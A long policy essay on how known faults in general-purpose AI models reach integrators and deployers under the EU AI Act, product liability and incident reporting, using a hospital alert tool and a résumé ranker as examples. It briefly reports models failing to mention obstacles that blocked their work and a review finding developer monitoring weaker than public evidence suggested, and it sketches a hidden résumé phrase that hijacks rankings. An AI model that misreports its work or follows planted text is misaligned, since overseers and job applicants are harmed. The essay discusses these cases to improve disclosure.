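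Deployers who share testing still need to check a system locally. Lyons and colleagues (2023) examined Epic's sepsis model at nine hospitals in one network and found that it ranked patients correctly 55% to 73% of the time, depending on the hospital. A clinic that relied on the best hospital's result could have been badly misled about how well the model worked for its own patients. A sensible clinic would check a few dozen of its own cases, or run the tool silently for a month.

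If a clinic can't do even that, it can choose a tool whose mistakes matter less. It might use a language model to draft appointment letters that a receptionist reads before sending, and monitor patients overnight with a simple risk score that its nurses can calculate by hand.

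## What developers tell deployers before use

To choose a tool whose mistakes matter less, a clinic has to know what mistakes each tool makes. Developers and integrators publish a good deal about their products' faults, but mostly for other readers.

### Cards and instructions

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card, a standard format for describing a trained model, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A card describes the model's intended use and its training and test data. It also gives separate results for different groups of people, so that a reader can see, for example, whether a smile detector works worse on older faces. Mitchell and colleagues wanted policymakers and affected people to read the cards too, but cards for language models mostly help engineers choose between models. A card might compare scores on public tests of coding and reasoning but not mention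 how the model treats gaps in a job applicant's work history.

A system card describes a model and the safeguards around it. Large developers usually publish one with each major release, and some cards exceed a hundred pages. In them, developers report tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or hacking, and explain why they thought the release was safe enough. The main readers are safety researchers, regulators and journalists. A hospital's safety officer might find nothing in a system card about how the model handles abbreviated nurses' notes.

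A finished product comes with instructions for use, written for the deployer. The alert tool's integrator writes them because it knows the product best, but it can include only the model faults it has found or heard about from the developer.

### Information duties in the AI Act

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the instructions for high-risk systems to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. They must give the accuracy the provider found in testing and anything known or foreseeable that could change it. They must also describe any "known or foreseeable circumstance" of use that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. An integrator that knew about the dropped negations would have to mention them. Even if it didn't know, it might have to warn about abbreviations, because a company that sells a tool for reading nurses'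 notes can foresee trouble with them.

Integrators get separate information under Article 53(1)(b), which covers general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, the developer's documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and contain at least the items in Annex XII. The list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, includes the model's intended tasks, its size and architecture, the formats it accepts, its licence and the origin of its training data. No item covers known faults or test results.

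A developer that did not disclose the dropped negations could argue that it had supplied everything listed in Annex XII. The integrator could answer that it cannot have a good understanding of the model's limitations without knowing that the model sometimes reverses the meaning of a medical note. The integrator has the better argument, because the Annex is only a minimum. But Article 53 also protects trade secrets and exempts most free and open-source models from this duty. It does not require developers to tell deployers anything, unless the deployers build their own systems on the model.

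The developer must also document its testing and evaluation results, but it only has to share them with the authorities, and only if they ask. A regulator could therefore see the test that found the dropped negations, but the integrator could not.

Two parts of Article 25 could fill this gap. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July 2026 amendments rewrote this paragraph, which now lists AI models among the things supplied, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 25* page. It exempts open-source tools but not open-source general-purpose models, so it is unclear how the developer of a freely downloadable model is meant to sign an agreement with everyone who builds on it.

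The amended Article 25(2) is more specific. When a company turns another provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes". An employer that repurposes a general chatbot to rank résumés therefore has a clearer right to be told about the gap penalty than a firm that builds a résumé tool on the same model.

The employer still loses this right if the chatbot's terms of use clearly rule out high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission was sceptical of similar disclaimers in draft guidelines from May 2026. Under the draft, a general-purpose system still counts as high-risk if its other materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The draft concerns how to classify systems, so it may not affect the exemption in Article 25(2).

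| Provision | Who informs whom | Known faults | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Integrator informs deployer | Must describe known or foreseeable risks | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Developer informs integrator | Must explain limitations, but no item for particular faults | August 2025 |
| Article 25(4) | Developer and integrator agree in writing | Whatever the integrator needs to comply | December 2027 or August 2028 |
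| Article 25(2) | Original provider informs the company that made the system high-risk | "Known limitations and failure modes", unless the provider ruled out such uses | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The only one of these duties now in force is the one that stops at the integrator and has no item for particular faults.

### The Code of Practice's form

Most developers will probably meet the Article 53 duty by filling in a form. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form, with boxes that show whether each row is for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", meaning integrators. Developers give integrators the relevant rows unprompted, but give the authorities theirs only on request.

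The form's rows for integrators follow Annex XII closely. A developer describes the model's intended uses in about 200 words and the systems it suits in up to 300. The form has no row for known faults or safety test results. It has a row for measures against bias in the training data, but only the authorities see it, so the résumé tool's integrator would not see those measures there.

Developers that sign the Code promise to supply, on request, any further information an integrator needs to understand the model's relevant limitations and comply with the Act. They normally have 14 days to do so and may still protect trade secrets. This promise is most useful to an integrator that already suspects a specific problem. The developer has to address a question about whether the model drops negations in abbreviated notes, but it may respond to a general question about problems by sending the same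 form again.

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta is not among them, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Developers that have not signed the transparency chapter must still obey Article 53, but they have to show compliance another way.

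Since July 2026, an integrator that thinks a developer has withheld required information can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires complainants to identify themselves and give reasons. A small integrator may hesitate to accuse the company that supplies its model, and it can't complain about a fault it doesn't know about. The channel isn't open to a hospital that only uses the integrator's tool.

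### Questions for a résumé tool's integrator

The November 2026 study *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* lists what an integrator would have to find out to comply with the Act. Researchers in Pisa worked with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. They imagined a recruitment system much like the résumé tool, built on another company's language model, used without further training. They then broke Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV of the Act into 94 requirements and wrote 488 questions about them.

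Many of the questions are about the integrator's own choices, such as which languages the tool supports and who labelled the test data. The answers to others depend on the developer. For example, the integrator must say whether it can see the whole computation behind a score, including the parts that third-party components perform. It must also say whether it has analysed the risk of model updates outside its control, and how accurate each stage of the tool is for particular groups of applicants.

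An integrator can answer some of these questions by experiment, even if the model is closed. The study suggests removing parts of a résumé to see how the score changes, which could well reveal the gap penalty. With an open model, the integrator could also analyse which features of the résumé influenced the score.

According to the study, integrators lack detailed information about the model's design, how the developer trained it, and the reasons and assumptions behind the main choices. The Act reserves this information for the authorities. The AI Office could help by recommending standard contract terms, but the researchers found that it had not yet published any.

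The researchers reached these conclusions by comparing legal texts. They didn't send the 488 questions to developers, so some integrators may get much more information from developers in private. They also didn't try the questions on a working recruitment system or involve job applicants. The list of missing information is based on what an integrator needs to prove compliance, which differs slightly from what it needs to prevent harm. An explanation of the training method would probably not reveal the gap penalty, but one page of test results might.

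### What the Transparency Index scored

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much developers make public by scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89% of the time.

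Thirty-six indicators cover what happens "downstream", after a developer releases a model. Companies satisfied 17.8 of them on average, with scores from 7 to 33. They did worse on the 34 indicators about the data, labour and computing power behind their models, satisfying 9.2 on average.

Only a few of the index's downstream indicators, such as documentation for responsible use, are directly useful to a company building on the model. Others cover the number of users, the largest government contracts and protection for whistleblowers. The index also counts only public information, so it misses anything a developer sends its customers privately. For these reasons, the index does not show that integrators receive half of what they need.

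The indicators for risks and capabilities are more relevant to hazards. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish evaluations but often describe their methods in too little detail for others to repeat them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that six companies, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, scored zero for basic information about the model itself.

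The average score has fallen since 2024 partly because the test became harder, with 55 of the 100 indicators new and others stricter. But some companies also stopped publishing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed in 2024 the computing power and energy used in training, but did not in 2025.

The three most open companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, and IBM scored 95. One company that declined to take part had told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms that sell to businesses, a claim that IBM's score makes hard to believe.

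### How a hazard gets lost

A warning can fail to reach users even if nobody hides it. Suppose a tester at the developer finds the dropped negations and records them in an internal report with several hundred other faults. The staff who write the system card leave the fault out because it affects very few documents. An engineer at the integrator hears about it on a support call, tells the model to preserve negations, sees some improvement and does nothing further. Nobody tells the colleague who writes the instructions for use. Even if the warning reached the instructions, the hospital's procurement office might file them and give nurses a one-page summary that omits it. If a warning has to pass through four people and each has an 80% chance of passing it on, it has a 41% chance of reaching the ward (0.8^4).

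In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its own coding agent, by adding instructions that are part of that product.

A company that builds a different product on GPT-6.2 Astra has to supply its own instructions. If the alert tool ran on that model and couldn't open a patient's latest blood results, it might assess the patient without reporting that they were missing. An integrator that read OpenAI's announcement would know about this fault and that instructions can help. It would also need the wording of those instructions and the test, to check whether the remedy works on nurses' notes. The hospital would need to know whether the integrator had done this.

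Safeguards can also depend on how a customer accesses the model. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. About a third of Claude's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, compared with 14% across all seven. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

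The nonprofit's reply suggests that missing safeguards were not the main cause of the errors. Anthropic's explanation should still worry integrators, because they normally build on the developer interface. An employer that tried the public chatbot before buying a tool based on the same model may have tested it with safeguards that the tool lacks. A developer should therefore state which safeguards come with each form of access.

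Developers also decide what the public version of a document leaves out. The evaluation group METR (October 2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR tended to agree, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. However, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A deployer that read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring. METR partly corrected this by publishing its conclusion, though not the examples.

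### Chemicals and medicines

Chemical suppliers have long had to pass hazard information down the supply chain. In the United States, the Hazard Communication Standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires a manufacturer or importer to write a safety data sheet with sixteen fixed headings for each hazardous chemical. Distributors must pass the sheet on to their business customers. Employers must train their workers and keep the sheets where workers can read them during a shift. If a labelled hazardous chemical arrives without a sheet, the employer must obtain one.

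A company that mixes chemicals is in much the same position as an integrator. It may rely on its suppliers' sheets unless it knows, or with reasonable diligence should know, that a sheet leaves out or misstates something required. A similar rule for AI would let the alert tool's integrator rely on the developer's documents until its own tests or its customers' complaints gave it reason to doubt them.

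Prescription drugs have a stricter system. The manufacturer writes the label, with the most serious dangers in a box at the top, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it before sale. The manufacturer generally warns the doctor, who is expected to warn the patient, much as a developer may sometimes rely on an integrator to warn users. The manufacturer must add a warning once there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a serious harm, without waiting for proof.

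| | Chemical | Prescription drug | General-purpose model in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the warning | Manufacturer or importer | Manufacturer, with FDA approval | Developer, with no item for particular faults |
| Who passes it on | Distributors and employers | Mainly doctors | Integrator, once Article 13 applies |
| Who needs to read it | Employers and workers | Doctors, then patients | Integrator, then deployer |

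Language models differ from chemicals and drugs in ways that limit what developers can tell deployers. A model's behavior changes with its instructions, tools and version, while benzene is equally toxic in every drum. A developer therefore can't list everything that might go wrong in somebody else's product. A drug company tests its product for particular illnesses and asks the FDA to approve those uses, but the developer of a general-purpose model sells it for almost any purpose and may never have considered its use for nurses' notes.

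Even the chemical system has produced poor safety data sheets. In *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* (2004), OSHA cited an expert review that found only 11% of the sheets it examined fully accurate on health effects, first aid, protective equipment and exposure limits. OSHA's standard also lets manufacturers classify a chemical's hazards from existing evidence, without testing it. A copy of this system for AI would help developers pass on information but would produce little new information.

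### Secrecy, security and overload

Developers can fairly keep their methods secret, but they can usually warn of a hazard without revealing them. A developer can disclose that its model drops negations in about one in 50 abbreviated notes without explaining how it trained the model. OSHA similarly lets a manufacturer withhold a chemical's identity as a trade secret but requires its safety data sheet to describe the chemical's properties and effects. A developer may also fear that competitors will quote its warnings to customers. This is a real disadvantage, but it would be smaller if every developer had to publish the same kind of warning.

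Security is a better reason for withholding details. Suppose a hidden phrase in a résumé makes the model rank it first. If the developer publishes the phrase before fixing the fault, applicants will use it. The developer can withhold the phrase and still publish what employers need to know, which is that hidden text can change the rankings and that converting résumés to plain visible text helps. It could give the phrase in confidence to integrators that need it for testing, though the phrase will leak if thousands of customers have it. An outside reviewer could check that the developer isn't using security as an excuse, much as METR did with Anthropic's withheld examples. Security doesn't justify withholding the dropped negations, because nobody gains much by triggering them.

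Too many warnings can be as useless as none. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those overrides were probably sensible, since the alerts were often irrelevant, but people who see many irrelevant alerts learn to ignore later ones. If a developer sent every integrator a list of 3,000 known weaknesses, the list would do more to protect the developer than to protect patients.

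### A minimum hazard notice

Requiring developers to write a short notice only for serious and specific faults could meet most of these objections. It would be sensible to require one when the developer has reproduced the fault, the fault could injure someone or make them lose something like a job or a loan in a use the developer permits, and an integrator wouldn't expect it just from knowing that language models make mistakes. The dropped negations and the gap penalty would both qualify, but an occasional clumsy sentence would not.

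The notice should fit on one page. For the dropped negations, it might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and versions | All releases from 3.0 to 3.2 |
| Fault | The model may omit "no" or "not" and reverse the meaning of a note |
| Conditions | Heavily abbreviated clinical notes in English |
| Frequency | 6 of 300 such notes in testing |
| Test set-up | Developer interface, standard safeguards on, no added instructions |
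| Precautions | Run a separate search for negations; the wording of a tested instruction is attached |
| Not tested | Other languages and dictated notes |
| Withheld | Nothing |
| Contact | A named team that answers questions about this fault |

Each entry should have a practical use. The hospital can use the conditions to choose its test cases. The frequency includes the number of notes tested so that readers can judge how uncertain the rate is. Six failures in 300 notes, for example, are compatible with a true rate from about 0.7% to 4.3%. The test set-up matters because safeguards can differ between products. The entry for withheld information at least shows when there is more to ask about.

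The developer should publish the notice as well as sending it to integrators, so that a deployer can find it without relying on everyone in between. The integrator should tell its customers which model its product uses, pass on the notices that apply, and say whether it has tested the precautions. In Colorado, an integrator will soon have to document its tool's known limitations anyway, and these notices would give it something to put in. The deployer needs one named person to read them and decide what staff should do differently. (Faults discovered after release need a quicker way to reach that person.)

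Some developers will define their faults narrowly to stay below the threshold, and a deployer may wrongly assume that a model with no notices has no faults. Developers should therefore provide a brief list of the uses they have tested alongside the notice. If clinical notes are not on the list, the hospital knows it must rely on its own tests and the integrator's.

Europe could do much of this without a new statute. Article 53(6) lets the Commission amend Annex XII in light of technological developments, so it could add an item for known faults. The AI Office could also put the same notice in its recommended contract terms. But the Annex covers only what developers give integrators, so hospitals would still depend on the integrator to pass the notice on, or on the developer to publish it.

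## How news of a hazard travels after deployment

Before release, a developer can warn only of the faults it has already found. Others turn up once employers and hospitals rely on the product, and every week of delay in warning them adds to the number of people affected.

Suppose the résumé tool has been in use for a year when a tester at the model's developer finds a new fault. The model treats "licenciatura", a university degree in much of Latin America, as a licence or short certificate, so it scores people who have one as if they had never been to university. The employer gets about 1,000 applications a month, and 20 of them are from people with this degree.

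### From the tester to the applicants

The developer first has to decide how much the fault matters. Its staff may see only a translation error that affects few documents, because they don't know that anyone uses the model to rank job applicants. If they put the fault at the bottom of a long list of repairs, they won't tell deployers about it.

A developer that takes a report of a hazard seriously needs to know whom to tell. If it rents out its model, it has an account for each customer, but the email address on the account may belong to somebody in the finance department. An integrator that rents the model through a cloud company may not be on the developer's customer list. A developer that lets anyone download its model has no list, so it can only publish a notice and hope that integrators read it.

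The developer may also fix the model without reporting the hazard. Its release note might read "improved handling of international credentials", and an engineer at the integrator who read that would have no reason to think that earlier scores were wrong. The developer might also update the model without publishing a note at all. New applicants then get better scores, but the employer never learns about the 240 people its tool has already misjudged. An integrator that has kept its product on an older version, perhaps to avoid surprises, doesn't get the fix either.

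An integrator that understands the fault still has to tell the employer. It may stay silent because it fears losing a customer or thinks its own fix is enough. If it does write, the contact named in the contract may be a procurement officer who has since left. Colorado will soon require notice of material updates.

Once the right person at the employer reads the message, the employer can suspend the tool, have recruiters read the affected résumés themselves, or install a repair and test it. If the developer's assessment, the two notices and the employer's decision take three weeks each, the employer will rank about 55 more people with the degree in those twelve weeks.

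The rejected applicants are last in line to hear of the fault. If the employer kept their résumés, it can search them for "licenciatura" and reconsider the people it finds. But neither the AI Act nor Colorado's new act expressly requires it to go back to people it rejected before it knew of the fault, and its lawyers may warn that doing so would invite claims. Hopkins and colleagues distinguish recourse, which halts a harm, from repair, which corrects it, and reparation, which compensates for it. An unannounced update halts the harm to future applicants but doesn't correct or compensate for the harm to the 240 already rejected.

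### The duty to warn after sale

American product law sometimes requires sellers to pass on what they learn after a sale. Under section 10 of the Third Restatement, a seller is liable for harm to persons or property that results from its failure to warn, if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. A reasonable seller would do so if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The seller knows of a substantial risk that the product will injure people or damage property, or reasonably should know of it.
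2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
3. The seller can get a warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

*Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway*, a 2012 case in the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, shows how the conditions work in a supply chain. Textron sold a golf car to a dealer in 2001, and the dealer leased it to a racetrack for a weekend in 2006. Roderick Jenks fell off the back and was seriously injured. The only warning about riding on the back was on the dashboard, where someone standing on the back would not see it.

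Three years before the accident, a lawyer wrote to Textron on behalf of the family of a person who had died falling off the back of another of its golf cars. The family wanted a warning on the back of the cars. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for more details but apparently didn't pass the letter on to anyone else in the company. Textron started putting warnings on the back in 2008.

Textron argued that Jenks and the racetrack already knew the danger. The judge replied that the second condition concerns what a reasonable seller would assume, not what the victim actually knew. He predicted that New Hampshire's highest court would recognise the duty, and he let the claimants present their evidence, but he did not decide whether Textron had breached the duty. Most states now recognise some version of it. In New Jersey, constructive knowledge acquired after the sale can trigger the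 duty, according to Riker's *After The Sale*.

Section 10 does little to protect the résumé tool's applicants, because losing a chance at a job is not harm to persons or property. It could matter a great deal to the hospital's patients if a court treated the alert tool as a product and the developer discovered the dropped negations only after hospitals had started using it. The owner of a golf car can be hard to trace after several sales, but a developer can email every integrator that rents its model at almost no cost, and each integrator knows which hospitals it bills. The developer of a downloadable model has a better excuse for not writing to each user, but not for failing to publish a warning.

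### Monitoring and incident reports under the AI Act

European law puts more of this work on the integrator, because the integrator is usually the provider of the finished system. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a written monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data, including data from deployers, on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for the plan but must issue guidance by 2 September 2027.

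*Article 73* of the European Union's AI Act requires the integrator to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and violations of laws protecting fundamental rights. The licenciatura fault could qualify if it led to unlawful discrimination. The integrator must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due within 15 days of the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An integrator that doesn't have all the facts in time can send an incomplete report first.

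The integrator must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. That rule does not bind the model's developer, which could update the model the same day and leave the integrator unable to reproduce the fault.

For AI medical devices such as the alert tool, Article 73 covers only violations of fundamental rights. A patient's death would instead fall under the reporting rules for medical devices.

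Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to December 2027 for the résumé tool and August 2028 for the alert tool. An integrator can therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor or report on yet. The Commission had still not published its final guidance on Article 73 in the summer of 2026, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

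The European Commission wants these reports to work as an "early warning system" (*Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, 2025). But the reports go to the authorities, and Article 73 does not require the integrator to tell its other customers. Article 20 partly fills the gap. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must correct it and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. That duty starts on the postponed dates.

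Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the EU AI Act classes as posing systemic risk, already have to report serious incidents to the AI Office. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report. These reports go to officials, so an integrator may not hear about the incident.

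### Reports from deployers and researchers

News of a hazard also has to travel from the deployer back to the developer. A recruiter who notices that applicants with a licenciatura always rank near the bottom would naturally contact the integrator's help desk. The help desk may close the complaint as a one-off, and even if an engineer recognises a fault in the model, somebody still has to find the right person at the developer.

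In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems run by developers, security organisations and public databases for reporting AI flaws and incidents. The forms had 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight shared or coordinated reports with other organisations. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know about the existing reporting options, so a recruiter probably wouldn't either.

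Four of the systems belonged to developers and covered only the developer's own products. Three of those four accepted only reports of vulnerabilities, weaknesses of the kind security specialists look for. Misreading a degree would be hard to fit into that category, because it involves no attack.

A report may reach the developer but lack the details that would make it useful. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version and how the user reached it, for example through a website or inside another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name, and an employer may not know even that. The researchers also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so someone who finds a flaw that affects several developers may have to report it to each one separately.

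In 2025, Longpre and others proposed coordinated disclosure for AI flaws, in which the person who finds a flaw and the companies that can fix it share what they know and agree when to publish. FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that builds on that proposal, adopts its broad definition of a flaw. The definition covers any behaviour that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone has been harmed, so it would include the licenciatura error.

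The tool has six required questions and produces one machine-readable report. The person reporting can keep the report or send it to several developers, security agencies and databases at once. The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several of the organisations that helped shape the tool have committed to connecting to it.

That is progress since 2025, but no evidence yet shows that the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. It also defers flaws that spread through supply chains to future work. A report on the résumé tool's model could reach the model's developer but not the integrator or any of the employers that use the résumé tool.

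### What companies disclosed about 1,901 incidents

An employer might hope to learn about faults from companies' public disclosures. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested one kind, the filings that companies make for investors with the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. They collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed both before and after the incident. They sorted incidents and filings into the same 24 types of risk and checked whether the company had mentioned that incident's type of risk.

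A language model read each incident record and its sources to identify the system's provider and deployer, using the AI Act's definitions. A second model repeated the work on a sample. Their agreement was 0.86 to 0.92 for providers and 0.66 to 0.84 for deployers, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so deployers were harder to identify from the records than providers.

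The main analysis left out companies that supplied only a component, such as the model inside another company's product. In the résumé case, it would have counted the integrator and the employer but not the model's developer. Including these suppliers added only 53 incidents and hardly changed the results. The number may be small because the databases rely on news coverage, and journalists often can't tell which model a product runs on.

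For half of the 1,901 incidents, the company mentioned the type of risk involved neither before the incident nor in its next filing. Companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%). Those that had only deployed a system were the least likely to have mentioned the type of risk beforehand, doing so in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for those that had only provided one. Companies rarely added a missing type of risk afterwards, and did so for just one of the 82 discrimination incidents where they had not already mentioned it.

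The share of incidents whose risk was never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the test for disclosure was lenient. Alphabet's warning that its AI work "may give rise to risks related to harmful content, inaccuracies" counted, though an employer would learn nothing from it about a particular fault.

The study shows that a deployer that relies on SEC filings for news of hazards usually won't find it there. It can't show whether companies warned their customers, because the filings only have to cover risks that matter to investors. An integrator that emailed every employer on the day it found a fault could still count as having disclosed nothing.

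### Aircraft and software notices

Aviation has a much better system. When the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. The directive lists the affected models, sometimes by serial number, and specifies what operators must do and by when. Nobody may legally fly an aircraft that doesn't comply. Owners have to register their aircraft, so the FAA also knows whom to notify.

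Even a directive can omit important information about a hazard. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, an emergency directive gave airlines three days to add a procedure to their flight manuals. The directive did not mention MCAS, the software that had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia four months later, killing all 157 people on board.

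Software notices are usually voluntary but just as specific. *CVE-2026-7260*, from Debian, which maintains a free operating system, describes a flaw that can crash PHP, a programming language that runs on a large share of the world's websites. The page lists the affected versions, such as PHP 8.4 releases before 8.4.24, and shows which Debian packages are vulnerable and which are fixed. Anyone who runs a server can check its PHP version against the page and know within a minute whether to act.

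The employer can't run that check on the résumé tool unless the integrator tells it which version of the model produced each score. A useful notice about a hosted model would include the dates when the faulty version was running, because the employer has no installed copy to inspect. The remedy should also cover past decisions, since updating the model doesn't reverse earlier rejections.

### The cost of a leak

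In October 2026, PHP's maintainers prepared fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists versions 5.4.0 to 8.5.11 as affected. The maintainers scheduled the release for 14:00 UTC on 21 October, but news of the flaws leaked earlier.

Administrators knew their servers were in danger before they could install a fix. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports of websites going offline as a precaution. Some people suggested changing a setting, but a PHP developer replied that "the only mitigation is patching / upgrading PHP". OffSeq, a security company that runs decoy servers to attract attackers, recorded the first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix came out.

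*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known attempt to exploit the flaws to 17 October, four days before the fix was released. Whoever made that attempt may not have learned of the flaws through the leak, so the leak may not be the only cause of the attacks. Mass attempts began shortly after the fix was released, when many servers were still running outdated versions.

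Keeping a bug quiet for longer was no solution either, because an attacker, or an AI system searching for flaws, can find the same bug independently at any time. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small team of maintainers had known about a bug since 2024.

The developer can publish the licenciatura fault at once, since it is no use to attackers. If a fault would help attackers, the developer of a hosted model can repair it before explaining it. The developer of a downloadable model, like PHP's maintainers, depends on every integrator to install the repair. That developer should have the repair ready before telling many people about the fault, and should ask whoever reported it whether they plan to publish. Only two of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues examined included this question.

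### When a notice becomes actual knowledge

Before the employer hears about the licenciatura fault, it has constructive knowledge at most. A notice can give it actual knowledge, but delivery alone is usually not enough. If the employer has not read the integrator's email, the reasoning in *Intel v. Sulyma* suggests that it does not actually know the email's contents, though a court could still easily find that it should have known.

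The employer normally acquires actual knowledge when an employee whose job involves the tool reads and understands the notice. Contract law can be stricter. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, an organisation has notice once the information reaches the person handling the transaction, or once it would have reached them if the organisation had used due diligence. An employer that manages its inbox poorly may therefore have notice for the purposes of its contract before anyone there reads the message.

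An employer can't learn of a fault from a notice that reads "Improved handling of international credentials." A public notice that names the faulty model gives the employer actual knowledge of a fault in that model, but not of a fault in its own tool if it doesn't know which model the tool uses. The notice is still a red flag, and one email to the integrator could settle whether the tool uses that model. A manager who reads the notice, thinks the tool is very probably affected and tells a colleague not to send that email is a strong candidate for willful blindness.

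Once the employer learns that its own tool has the fault, it can no longer call further rejections an unlucky surprise. If it keeps telling applicants that the tool recognises foreign degrees, it is knowingly making a false statement. The date it found out may therefore determine which rejections it has to answer for, and an integrator can establish that date by asking the employer to confirm that it has read the notice.

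## Whether the rules reward not looking

When liability depends on what an organisation knew, a test, like a confirmed hazard notice, creates evidence against it by recording what it knew and when. A hospital that tests its alert tool and finds the dropped negations has a dated report that a patient's lawyer can demand, while a hospital that never tested has no such report.

Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, describe this happening in American lawsuits over AI products. Claimants' lawyers obtain internal design discussions and testing data before trial, then tell jurors that the company knew the risk and put speed first. The same records can also help a defendant. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, testing protocols and monitoring may be critical when courts decide what a company should have anticipated.

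### When a test pays for itself

In the earlier example, the hospital put the chance of a serious flaw at 10%. Testing would cost $40,000 plus an expected $30,000 for repairs and would prevent an expected $200,000 of harm, so under the Hand formula a careful hospital would test. This assumes that the test always finds any serious flaw and that the hospital then fixes it.

A hospital that considers only its own budget ignores harm it won't have to pay for. Let q be the chance that a court makes it pay for a missed flaw. Not testing then costs it $200,000 × q, and testing is cheaper only if

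$200,000 × q > $70,000, or q > 0.35

The value of q depends heavily on what the patient's family has to prove. For illustration, suppose families trace half of the harm to the tool and sue over it:

| Liability depends on | Share of lawsuits the families win | q | Cost of not testing | Cheaper to test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | 0% | 0 | $0 | No |
| Willful blindness | 0% | 0 | $0 | No |
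| Constructive knowledge | 60% | 0.30 | $60,000 | No |
| Strict liability | 90% | 0.45 | $90,000 | Yes |

A hospital that never tested doesn't know about the flaw, so it wins if the family must prove actual knowledge. Willful blindness doesn't help the family, because the *Global-Tech* test requires a belief that a flaw is highly probable, and this hospital thinks one is only 10% likely. Under a constructive knowledge standard, the hospital still doesn't test, but the decision is close. If families won 80% of their lawsuits instead of 60%, q would be 0.40 and the hospital would test.

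A patient would normally sue for negligence, so the first two rows matter mostly for other claims, such as charges under criminal statutes that require knowledge. The last row could apply to the integrator that sells the tool, but not to an American hospital that only uses it.

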